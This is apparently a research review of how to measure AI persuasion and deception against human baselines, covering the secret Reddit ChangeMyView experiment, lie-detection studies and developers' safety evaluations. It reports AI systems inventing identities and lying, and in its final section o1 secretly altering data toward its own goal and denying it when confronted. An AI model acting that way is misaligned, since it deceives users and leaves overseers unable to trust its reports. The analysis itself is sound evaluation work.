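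The percentiles are also less precise than they look. The confidence interval for the Personalization version goes down to 13%, which is between the rates of the other two versions. An AI with that success rate would therefore be between the 89th and 99th percentiles of all users, and between the 75th and 97th percentiles of experts. These ranges are too wide to show whether the AI passes a threshold at the 95th percentile.

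### Invented identities

The AI also lied about who it was, claiming among other things to be a male survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, a former surrogate mother and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An honest person can't choose a new life story for every thread. The comparison with humans is therefore partly between a persuader that deceives freely and people who mostly don't, although some forum users surely invent things too.

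In the main later reanalysis, *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) studied 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the tactics in each comment. According to these labels, the AI claimed a personal, professional or experiential identity in 42.9% of comments, cited outside sources such as laws or research in 74.8%, and disagreed with or corrected the poster in 93.3%.

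Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier research on human comments from the forum, which found that most made no claim to authority. They didn't compare the AI's comments with human ones in the same threads, so differences in subject could explain some of the contrast. The labels are also uncertain. Two human raters agreed closely with the model, but Jaidka and Ahmed had revised their instructions using the same examples, and they treat the accuracy figures as an upper limit. They describe appeals to confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but the model found them in 24.4% of comments, which ranks fifth among the eight biases they looked for.

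For setting a threshold, it would be most useful to know whether the false identities won more deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test this, and the released comments aren't labeled by which version of the AI wrote them. If the lies did help, the 18% rate partly measures deception. A policy concerned with misuse should count deception as part of the AI's ability, because a real manipulator would lie too, but a policy that compares only how well AI and people argue should exclude it.

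### Consent and the aftermath

The forum's users had not agreed to take part. According to The Decoder, however, the team told the AI in its instructions that users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The team maintained that a researcher had checked every comment for harmful content, yet one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

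The university's ethics committee for arts and social sciences saw the plan in April 2024. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow Reddit's rules. The university told 404 Media, in *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, that this advice was not legally binding. According to Pursuit, the committee approved a plan to use arguments based on values, and the team never sought approval for the switch to personalised replies.

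The team contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators informed the forum on 26 April. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to suppress the results because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

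The researchers first defended the study as important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They later apologised and decided not to publish. The university then told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. As of October 2026, neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced how the legal demands or the university's internal investigation ended.

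Some critics would have accepted a different version of the study. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that researchers can sometimes do without prior consent if no other method would answer the question and the risk is low. She would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, explain the study to participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. In her view, the false claims of trauma probably meant the study was not low-risk. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and they cited OpenAI's test as one that used forum data without experimenting on anyone.

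### Relying on results nobody has reviewed

The breach of consent ended the process that might have caught mistakes in the delta rates, though it doesn't make the rates wrong. The only account of the results is a short abstract that the team wrote while the experiment was still running. Outsiders can read the AI's comments, but without the version labels they can't recalculate the 18% or find out whether deletions affected one version more than another. The team did register its plans in advance, which counts in its favour.

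The finding that AI-written comments change minds more often than the average human comment deserves moderate weight, because it holds for every choice of denominator above and agrees with the controlled experiments on newer models. The exact percentiles deserve very little weight. The 99th-percentile result depends on 478 posts, an unexplained treatment of deleted threads and data that nobody else can check, so it shouldn't trigger a halt in training under a safety policy.

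A better field experiment would be hard to run. Ethical rules would probably require the moderators' agreement, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Labelling the comments as AI-written would change what the experiment measures, since posters might award fewer or more deltas to a commenter they know is an AI. As a compromise, researchers could tell the forum that some commenters during a given month will be AIs, and identify them only at the end. Posters would be more suspicious than usual, but equally so of human and AI commenters, so the comparison might still be fair.

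## How well people detect lies and AI-written text

People who judge a stranger's honesty without special tools or training are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Limited evidence suggests that people are about as bad at detecting lies told by AI. Recognising AI-written text is a separate skill, and some people are very good at it.

### The 54% figure

The standard estimate of how well people detect lies comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled 206 reports. In these reports, 24,483 people judged the honesty of 4,435 others. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 messages lasting just under a minute. The judges, mostly college students, didn't know the speakers and had to decide on the spot. Usually, half of the messages were lies.

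On average, judges classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies correctly, which gives the overall accuracy of 54%. They mistook the other 39% of truths for lies, so they were only 8 percentage points more likely to disbelieve a lie than a truth.

Judges' accuracy varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points after Bond and DePaulo removed the variation due to chance. The best group of judges scored 73% and the worst 31%, but extreme scores came mostly from small samples. Judges did somewhat better if they had seen the speaker before (56%, against 52% if they had not), and no better than guessing when they had video without sound. They were not significantly less accurate with written transcripts than with sound recordings, which suggests that the average is a fair starting point for lies told in text.

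The gap between 61% and 47% reflects truth bias, the tendency to assume that people are honest. Timothy Levine's truth-default theory considers this tendency sensible because most of what people hear is true. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) adds that the best ways to catch a lie are evidence and confessions, and that most laboratory tests rule out both.

Truth bias is probably stronger outside the laboratory. Asking participants "truth or lie?" makes them consider the possibility of a lie, which they would normally ignore, yet they still answered "truth" 56% of the time. Experiments also contain far more lies than most conversations do. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind.

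### Training and structured methods

Professional experience doesn't help people much in catching lies. In 19 of the studies, professionals such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors judged the same messages as laypeople and were no more accurate. Some of the other evidence suggests that professionals are more suspicious, so they catch more lies but also disbelieve more honest people.

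Structured methods work better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, cite meta-analyses of two kinds:

- Content analysis reaches about 70%. An analyst scores a transcript for features that are more common in honest accounts, such as details of what the speaker saw and heard, and where and when it happened.
- Interviews that increase cognitive load reach about 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. The interviewer makes the task mentally harder, for example by asking for the story in reverse order, on the theory that liars are already working harder than honest people.

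These gains require somebody to conduct the interview or score the transcript, and a person reading a message from a stranger can rarely do either.

Both methods would probably also work less well on AI, because they rely on how human memory and effort work. A language model that describes a car accident has no memory of one, whether or not the accident happened, and it can probably produce convincing detail as easily for a false account as for a true one. A model's false accounts may differ from its true ones in other ways, but researchers would have to find and test those differences separately.

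### Software that detects lies

Loconte, Festor and colleagues also pooled results for 3,653 automated classifiers, which are programs trained on examples of honest and deceptive text. When half of the statements were lies, the classifiers averaged 74.4% accuracy (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). This is about 20 percentage points better than unaided people, but close to what people achieve when they apply structured methods by hand. Newer and more complex language models did not improve the results much, so the researchers suggest a ceiling of 70% to 75% for detecting lies from words alone.

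Even that figure may be too high, because only 24% of the classifiers were tested on data from a source other than the one they were trained on. After adjustment for other differences, those classifiers scored about 5 points lower than the ones tested on data from their training source. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspect that many classifiers don't detect deception at all. Some datasets combine genuine reviews from a website with fake ones that researchers commissioned, so a classifier could score well by learning how the two sources differ. To avoid this, Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to argue for a given statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the statement. Classifiers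 that had done well on older datasets fell to near chance on these arguments, in both German and English.

This is a good reason not to assume that a classifier with 74% accuracy on fake hotel reviews would do equally well on a chatbot's investment advice. It doesn't prove that all text lacks signs of deception. An argument may contain fewer of these signs than an account of the writer's own experience, because people can argue for a view they don't hold without inventing any events.

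General-purpose language models are no better than people at detecting lies. Markowitz and Levine had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge whether 700 statements by humans were honest. The models were right 54.6% of the time on their own and 54.5% with access to research on one of seven theories of deception. The share of statements they judged honest ranged from 32% to 88% depending on the theory, but their accuracy changed little.

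### Ten lies among a hundred messages

Most of these accuracy figures are for sets of messages in which half are lies. Suppose instead that a person reads 100 messages, of which 10 are lies, and flags 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths, the average rates in Bond and DePaulo. They would flag 4.7 lies and 35.1 truths, so only about 12% of the flagged messages would be lies. That is slightly more than the 10% they would get by flagging messages at random.

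The table compares this person with better detectors, on the assumption that each of those is equally accurate for truths and lies.

| Detector | Lies caught (of 10) | Truths wrongly flagged (of 90) | Accusations that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 4.7 | 35.1 | 12% | 59.6% |
| Structured method (70%) | 7.0 | 27.0 | 21% | 70.0% |
| Automated classifier (74.4%) | 7.4 | 23.0 | 24% | 74.4% |
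| Someone who believes everything | 0 | 0 | – | 90.0% |

The person in the last row has the highest accuracy but catches no lies. When lies are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how often someone believes true statements. A deception threshold based on overall accuracy would therefore need to include the share of lies in the test, or be replaced by separate rates for lies and truths.

Real people would probably flag fewer than 40 messages in 100 if they expected most of them to be honest. They would then make fewer false accusations than the table shows, but also catch fewer lies.

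### Lies told by AI

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) came close to a direct test of whether AI lies are harder to catch than human lies. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, they showed 697 people true and false tweets, some written by Twitter users and some by GPT-3. According to the summary in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, participants recognised false tweets with an average score of 0.92 when a person had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had. The difference is small but statistically significant (P = 0.0032).

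Both scores are far above 54% because participants judged whether a claim was true and could use what they already knew about the subject. Someone who knows that vaccines don't cause autism can reject a tweet that claims they do without noticing anything suspicious in how it is written. Bond and DePaulo's judges had no such knowledge to use when a stranger described a day at work. The tweet experiment therefore measured resistance to misinformation more than the ability to detect lies.

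*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could detect an AI's lies by questioning it. Visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective game against two copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Both copies were suspects in a fictional crime, such as the theft of bank passwords. The researchers instructed one to answer truthfully and allowed the other to lie. Players could ask each up to four questions and then had to decide which one to shut down.

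Players chose the deceptive suspect in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so players probably did slightly better than guessing. Those who used all eight questions did no better than average. Players who directly accused a suspect did worse (50.6%) than those who didn't (60.2%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds, or because the accusation gave the model a chance to deny it convincingly.

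The experiment didn't include human liars, but the result can be roughly compared with Bond and DePaulo's. Choosing the liar from a pair is easier than judging one person alone, so 56.6% here isn't directly comparable with their 54%. Bond and DePaulo also report a measure called d′, which is the difference between how honest truths and lies seem on average, in standard deviations. Their average was 0.24. If apparent honesty follows a bell curve, the expected accuracy is:

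- Φ(0.24 ÷ 2) = 55% for one message at a time, if the judge has no bias towards either answer
- Φ(0.24 ÷ √2) = 57% for choosing the liar from a pair

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average. The players' 56.6% is almost exactly what this calculation predicts for human liars. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the players could ask questions, unlike most of Bond and DePaulo's judges. Still, it suggests that GPT-4.1 lied about as well as an ordinary person.

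GPT-4.1's answers contained signs of deception, but players seem not to have noticed them. The deceptive copy asked questions back three times as often as the truthful one, and it used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful copy. A simple classifier based on four features of style identified the deceptive copy 75.6% of the time. However, the classifier had an advantage because it had trained on other games with the same model and instructions, whereas the players, who were festival visitors, had usually seen neither.

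*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses of human lie detection, tests whether people perform poorly because they rely on the wrong signs or because there are few useful signs to find. The detective game fits the first explanation, and the German and English arguments fit the second. If useful signs exist, training or software could help people find them, but a user could easily remove a sign such as hedging by instructing an AI model not to hedge.

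Claude succeeded in promoting wrong answers in the quiz, and in the contest with champion debaters, the people being persuaded failed to notice inaccurate claims. These results also suggest that people are poor at catching falsehoods from AI. But participants weren't asked to look for lies in either experiment, so the results show how people behave when they aren't on guard. This is closer to everyday life, but it doesn't measure how accurately people can detect lies.

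The direct evidence consists mostly of a comparison on tweets that used a very old model and a game that had no human liars. Neither tested a 2026 model or a lie with serious consequences. The game also measured whether players could identify a suspect who was free to lie. This differs slightly from catching a particular lie, because that suspect could also tell the truth.

### Recognising AI-written text

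Authorship detection means telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The best-known version is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges did no better than chance at identifying GPT-4 after five minutes. Jones and Bergen suspect people would do worse in ordinary life, where they aren't looking for a machine.

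In a later version, published in 2025, Jones and Bergen had each judge talk to a person and an AI at the same time and decide which was the human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers told the model to adopt a humanlike persona. Such instructions greatly affect how often people detect the AI. In the GPT-4 debate trial, where the model had no such persona, about three quarters of its opponents identified it as an AI.

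Practice also affects how well people detect AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether articles were written by humans or AI. Those who seldom used AI for writing did little better than guessing, but the majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles. The articles were longer and more polished than chat messages, which may give experienced readers more clues.

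Spotting an AI and spotting a lie are separate tasks, though these results are sometimes taken as evidence about deception in general. Participants in the tweet study couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones, yet they recognised about nine in ten of the false tweets. Players in the detective game knew that both suspects were AI, so spotting AI wouldn't have helped them, and they picked the wrong suspect 43% of the time.

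Detecting lies and detecting AI-written text overlap when the lie is about being human. The AI on ChangeMyView claimed to be a trauma counsellor, and a reader who recognised it as an AI would have known that this was false, but not whether its statistics were correct. A rule against impersonating people could therefore reasonably use a Turing test, while a rule against false claims about investments or medicines needs a test of whether people believe the claims.

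### What a comparison with human liars would measure

The low human baseline creates a problem for relative thresholds. If a policy requires AI lies to be no harder to catch than human ones, a model would comply even if people caught only 47% of its lies and missed the other 53%.

Even a perfect liar would also score only slightly better than an average one. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people suspect liars 47% of the time and honest speakers 39% of the time. A perfect liar would be suspected only as often as an honest person, a difference from the average liar of 8 points for lies, or 4 points of overall accuracy. To distinguish an accuracy of 54% from one of 50% by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), a developer would need about 2,400 independent judgments of AI messages and as many of human ones, whereas the detective game had 415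 judgments.

A model could also break the rule without being very dangerous. People found GPT-3's false tweets slightly harder to recognise than false tweets written by humans, but they still recognised nearly all of them. Read strictly, the rule would have required action on GPT-3, a model from 2020, yet it could allow a far more capable model whose lies people miss half the time.

Comparing humans and AI by how often their lies are detected also leaves out how many lies each tells. If people miss 53% of lies, a fraudster who tells 20 people a false story each day deceives about 11 of them. An AI with the same detection rate that tells the story to 20,000 people a day deceives about 10,600.

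When people describe how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people said the discovery took days, weeks or even months and relied on physical evidence or other people. A test that ends after one judgment therefore overestimates the success of lies that somebody will later check. But the first judgment may be the only one that matters if the lie leads to a bank transfer that can't be reversed.

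### Which people should do the detecting

The best choice of detectors depends on whom the threshold is meant to protect. Laypeople are the right judges for scams and election messages because they receive them. The test should resemble their situation, with mostly honest messages and no warning that some are lies. Using police officers instead would make little difference unless they had a structured method, which the public will rarely have.

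Trained interviewers would suit narrower tests, such as whether a model can keep up a false story under expert questioning. Researchers would first have to develop interviewing methods for AI. The detective game suggests that they might do better to start with style than with the facts of the story. Players who asked about specific facts of the case did no better than those who didn't, possibly because both suspects knew those facts equally well.

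54% is the wrong baseline for the Beijing red line on misleading designers or regulators, because they have more to go on than a one-minute message from a stranger. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times in different words and compare its answers with records of what it did. Designers can also examine its internal workings. This is much more like slowly discovering lies through evidence than like a laboratory test. A model that could consistently deceive people with those advantages would be far more alarming than one that deceived festival visitors.

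Their tools are not yet well proven, though. *Did you lie?* (2026), which tests lie detectors for language models on 31 models with publicly available weights, notes that most earlier evidence came from models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024. The little evidence from more capable models was discouraging. Detectors that work when researchers tell a model to lie may also fail when a model has learned to lie during training, the case that worries designers most. Researchers can test this by training a model to lie, but they then have to check that it believes something other than what it claims, because otherwise they would be testing the detector on honest mistakes.

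An accurate lie detector could still fail if the people using it ignored its verdicts. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people written statements along with verdicts from a supposed AI lie detector. People followed the detector more when they knew it was right 89% of the time rather than 54%. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially if it accused someone of lying. Their adjustments either made the results worse or had no effect. In an earlier experiment the researchers cite, software was right 69% of the time on its own, but letting people overrule it reduced accuracy to chance.

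Those participants were judging other people, and part of their reluctance may have come from the awkwardness of calling someone a liar. Engineers may find it easier to accuse a model, although they could have commercial reasons to believe it. A realistic test for the red line would therefore cover the whole process of checking a model. Independent researchers could give a developer's safety team some models trained to conceal a dangerous ability and some with no such ability, then measure how many of each the team identified correctly with all of its usual tools and time.

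## Which thresholds have been met under each baseline

In text conversation, AI models have met any threshold that requires them to change minds more than ordinary people, tournament winners or elite debaters do. They have not met a threshold that requires them to beat experts when both write at the same speed and length, or to convince almost any person. Developers' published assessments of their own models are milder, partly because most of their tests include no human persuader.

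### Seven possible rules

The table applies seven possible rules to the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, whose contest covers the widest range of human baselines. Leads are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A rule that requires the AI to be better than a group counts as met if the whole interval is above zero.

| Possible rule | Figure used | Verdict | What could overturn it |
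|---|---|---|---|
| More persuasive than the typical layperson | Lead of 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) over random laypeople | Met | A contest by voice or in person, or with people who didn't volunteer to talk |
| More persuasive than tournament winners | Lead of 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | Met | The same, or letting the winners paste in prepared answers |
| More persuasive than elite debaters | Lead of 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | Met | The same, or much longer training against the AI |
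| More persuasive than the best individual tested | 13.9 for the AI, 9.9 for the best person | Met on the best estimates | More conversations per person, since the individual estimates are noisy |
| More persuasive than experts at equal speed and length | Lead of 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) over coached debaters | Not met | A newer model that makes better use of about 50 words |
| Still more persuasive months later | Lead of 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) over all human persuaders | Met, narrowly | A preregistered follow-up with fewer dropouts |
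| Able to convince almost anyone | 48% of initial opponents ended up in support | Not met | Repeated conversations, or models trained to persuade |

The first three verdicts are the most secure. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effect was still measurable five to ten months later, which would be hard to explain if people had changed their ratings just to please the researchers.

The "months later" verdict has weaker support. About 69% of the persuadees in the three opinion experiments (2,782 of 4,055) answered the follow-up. The comparison also pools all the human persuaders, including the random laypeople who held about a fifth of the original human conversations, so it doesn't show that the AI was still ahead of elite debaters. The AI's overall lead fell from 5.6 points to 1.5, or 27% of its original size. If its lead over the debaters shrank in the same proportion, it fell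 from 4.6 points to about 1.2, which is probably too small to distinguish from zero with so few conversations.

The 48% in the last row is the share of a policy's initial opponents who supported it after talking to the AI. The human groups converted between 24% and 34% of such opponents. Some of these people might have changed sides without any persuasion, so we can't attribute all of the 48% to the AI. Even if the AI caused every switch, just over half of the opponents it talked to did not switch after a single conversation of about 14 minutes. OpenAI's old Critical level was stricter still, because it required people to act against their own interest.

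Repeated conversations could change this verdict, but nobody has run the experiment. Suppose each further conversation converted 48% of the people still opposed, and nobody changed back. After five conversations, 1 − 0.52⁵ = 96% would be in support, which most readers would accept as "almost anyone". Both assumptions are generous to the AI, since someone who resists the first conversation is probably harder to convince than average, and most of the measured effect wore off within months.

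The two "not met" verdicts are also more likely to change, because the contest ended in May 2026 and later models are more likely to be better at persuasion than worse.

### How large a lead

A policy might require a minimum lead so that trivial differences don't trigger action. The AI's lead over elite debaters shows how much the choice of minimum matters. The interval for that lead runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points, which implies a standard error of (6.1 − 3.1) ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 0.77 points.

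The result meets a 3-point threshold, because the whole interval is above 3, but not a 7-point threshold, because the whole interval is below 7. Five points is inside the interval, so the experiment neither establishes nor rules out a lead that large. The best estimate is 0.4 points below 5, or about half a standard error. If all sizes of lead were considered equally likely before the experiment, the chance that the true lead is above 5 points would be about 30%.

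Whether the 5-point rule calls for action then depends on the policy's burden of proof. If the policy requires action only when evaluators are confident that a model has crossed the threshold, they should use the lower end, and no action follows. If it requires action unless they can rule that out, they should use the upper end, and action follows. Google DeepMind takes the second approach in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When it can't rule out that a model has reached one of its levels, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards.

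Hackenburg and colleagues' other estimate of the same lead, 6.0 points, doesn't establish a lead of at least 5 points either, because its interval starts at 4.6. To raise the lower end to 5, the researchers would need to shrink the margin of error from 1.4 points to 1.0, which would take about twice as much data.

The AI's lead meets the 3-point rule by only 0.1 points, so a small bias could overturn the result. For example, in the first two experiments, somewhat fewer people dropped out of conversations with the AI than out of conversations with humans. The researchers checked that the AI would still be ahead under the least favourable assumptions about the missing people, but this doesn't guarantee that its lead would still be above 3 points.

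The choice of topics and of people to persuade could matter more. The AI's lead over all the human persuaders in the first two experiments ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, depending on the policy proposal. It was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the proposal at the start (the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 among those fairly supportive (the 75th). A developer who wanted to stay under a 5-point threshold could therefore test its model mostly on people who were already fairly supportive.

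The results differ again if the threshold is a multiple of the human baseline. If action were required once AI was twice as persuasive as humans, the threshold would be met for random laypeople, but not for tournament winners (1.8 times) or elite debaters (1.6 times). The result for canvassers is close, at 1.9 times. The AI would be twice as persuasive as they are if their true effect were 6.4 points instead of the estimated 6.9, and the interval for that estimate runs from 5.4 to 8.5.

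### Ratios, gains and failures on ChangeMyView

Success rates are even more sensitive to how a rule is worded. In the Zurich field experiment, the AI's best version won a delta for 18.0% of its comments and people won one for 2.7%. There are at least three accurate ways to describe this:

- As a ratio, the AI succeeded 18.0 ÷ 2.7 = 6.7 times as often as people.
- As a gain, it changed 18.0 − 2.7 = 15.3 more minds per 100 comments.
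- As a failure rate, it changed nobody's mind with 82% of its comments, or about four in five.

If a rule required action when the AI reached three times the human success rate, the AI would exceed that threshold by a factor of two. If the rule required the AI to change 20 more minds per 100 people than humans do, it would fall short by about 5. It would fall far short of a rule that required it to succeed more than half the time.

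Ratios look large here because people so rarely succeed on the forum. In the contest with skilled humans, the AI converted 48% of opponents, which was 16.5 points more than the human persuaders did (12.9 to 20.1). That is a slightly bigger gain than on ChangeMyView, but the ratio is only about 1.5. A "three times the human rate" rule would therefore apply to the forum but not to the contest, although the AI gained about as many extra minds per 100 attempts in both. (A delta and a change of sides aren't quite the same thing, so the comparison is rough.)

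If the AI's comments on posts that later disappeared count as failures, the ratio falls to 2.4 and the gain to about 4 points, so the AI does not meet even the threefold rule.

### OpenAI's "Medium" for o1

For o1's Medium rating, OpenAI used the archived ChangeMyView replies described earlier as the human baseline. It called the model's persuasive abilities "human-level".

None of OpenAI's three other persuasion tests compared AI with people. In one, raters chose the more persuasive of two political social media posts, both written by AI. A version of o1 without the full safety training won 47.1% of the time against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The released version has no score because it refused to write the posts. The other two tests were games in which o1 tried to get money or a codeword out of GPT-4o.

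The Medium rating was therefore based on one human comparison, which used single replies instead of conversations. OpenAI described its tests as a lower bound on the risk, and noted that talking to a model for weeks or months might have effects the tests didn't capture. GPT-4o scored in the same percentile range as o1, and a ChatGPT version of it was later one of the six models in the contest with skilled humans. This suggests that a Medium rating based on single replies isn't good evidence of how a model would do in conversation, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4o alone would beat elite debaters, because the models' headline lead is pooled across all six.

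### Google DeepMind's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's critical level for harmful manipulation. As in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, some of the 610 UK participants talked to a chatbot instructed to be manipulative and the rest read information cards. The two baselines were the cards and the company's previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

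Both models did significantly better than the cards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's results were also not close to the company's alert threshold, an early warning set below the critical level. The report doesn't give that threshold, so outsiders can't check how far below it the model was.

In a study of this size, "not significantly better" is weak evidence of no improvement. The company reports 421 people in the chatbot group. Even if it tested each model on that many people, it would have had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 10 percentage points or more in the share who changed their minds. It could easily have missed a smaller improvement, and such improvements can add up over several releases, as Raman and colleagues warned.

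Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the six models in the contest with skilled humans. As a group, those models out-persuaded elite debaters, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro is well below Google DeepMind's level for manipulation. Both findings can be true because the contest compared models with people, while Google DeepMind's level concerns whether a model would add severe harm. The company's tests therefore don't show that the model is a mediocre persuader.

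The company made this judgement under version 3.0 of its framework. The move to version 3.1, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* dates to April 2026, wouldn't change the judgement by itself, but Google has released newer models since then.

### xAI's models against its own limit

xAI's limit for release, a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, has produced the clearest verdicts. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports rates of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20, so both models pass. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, did not. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post on the company's policy, it had a rate of 71.9% and xAI released it anyway, within about a week of publishing the limit.

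xAI's explanation was that the coding model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The second reason isn't very reassuring, because a coding model can also deceive its user, for instance about whether its code works. The post also objects to the test itself, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues its own goals with disastrous results. If that is right, neither the passes nor the failure reveal much about the risk the limit is supposed to control.

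Grok 4.20 may also have told the truth less than 73% of the time, because xAI's 27% figure counts lies but not evasive answers. xAI has no score for the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20, because the test replaces instructions that the agents need.

The 50% limit on MASK has stayed the same while the test has changed. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes MASK as a set of 1,000 questions, but the Grok 4.20 results come from a modified version. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, lists a test called "MASK-Rectified" in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. It also corrected the MASK result in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publication. A 50% limit means the same thing from one model to the next only if the questions and scoring stay the same.

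xAI warns of models that are "superhuman" at manipulating beliefs, which implies a comparison with people. Its manipulation test is the codeword game that OpenAI also used. Grok 4.20 tricked a small AI model, Grok 3 Mini, into saying the codeword in 8% of games, down from 13% for Grok 4. In the same results table, xAI gives human scores for six biology and chemistry tests but none for manipulation.

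xAI calls the game particularly simple and concludes from the low score that Grok 4.20 doesn't pose a significant persuasion risk. But Grok 4.20 was another of the six models in the contest with skilled humans. Slipping a secret word into a conversation is a different skill from changing someone's mind about a policy, and a low score on the first can't rule out a high one on the second.

### Zone ratings from Shanghai

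In its first ratings, in July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory put most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, past the early warning but short of the red line. The lab said this was because the models influenced people effectively, so the baseline was the size of that influence, not whether the models persuaded better than humans. For strategic deception, it put most models in the green zone and some reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) in the yellow.

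Shanghai's yellow line and Google DeepMind's alert threshold have similar purposes, yet most models in the Shanghai evaluation had crossed the yellow line, while Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold. The Shanghai evaluation didn't include Gemini 3 Pro, which came out four months later. But a newer model is unlikely to be much less persuasive than its predecessors, so the difference probably comes mostly from where each organisation set its threshold.

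### Deception on instruction

The evidence is thinner for models told to deceive. Only three of the tests in this table compared the AI with people doing the same task.

| Test and model | Result for the AI | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for wrong quiz answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Quiz takers complied 45.7% of the time | Paid laypeople: 35.4% |
| Writing false tweets, GPT-3 | Readers' recognition score of 0.89 | Twitter users: 0.92 |
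| Week-long friendship scam, Claude-based agent | 46% of targets agreed to install an app | One scammer: 18% |
| Detective game, GPT-4.1 | Players picked out the deceptive suspect 56.6% of the time | None |
| Con-artist game, o1 | GPT-4o paid in 27% of conversations | None |
| Codeword game, Grok 4.20 | Grok 3 Mini said the word in 8% of games | None |
| Conversations with manipulative instructions, Gemini 3 Pro | More effective than cards on most measures | None |

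The quiz results would meet a threshold that required action once an AI deceived people better than paid laypeople did. The tweet results also support this, but the margin was small and the model was very old.

No study has shown that an AI meets a threshold based on skilled deceivers. The only test of such a threshold is the small scam experiment. If the AI and the scammer were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in the table, in either direction, would appear by chance about one time in ten.

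The con-artist game lacks a human baseline, and which version of o1 looks more dangerous in it depends on whether the threshold counts victims or losses. OpenAI gave GPT-4o an imaginary $100 and had o1 try to talk it into paying. The released version of o1 got a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations but collected only 4% of the money, or about $15 per payment. The version without the full safety training got fewer payments (24%) but more money (5%), or about $21 per payment.

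Tests of whether models deceive without being told to have no human comparison either, and their results depend heavily on the situation. OpenAI used an AI monitor to check 102,443 responses to ordinary prompts from o1-preview, an early version of o1, and the monitor flagged 180 (0.17%) as deceptive. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, gave the same model a goal and then let it discover that its developer wanted something else. In one of these scenarios, the model secretly altered data to advance that goal 26% of the time. The model would exceed a 1% deception threshold in Apollo's scenario but not in OpenAI's check.

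For the full o1, the rate in that scenario was 19%, and it fell to 6% when Apollo didn't tell the model to pursue its goal at all costs. When confronted about such behaviour, o1 denied it or made up an explanation 99% of the time. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing what people would do, and Apollo's results include no human comparison. An employee whose instructions conflict with the company's aims might also manipulate the figures and deny it afterwards.

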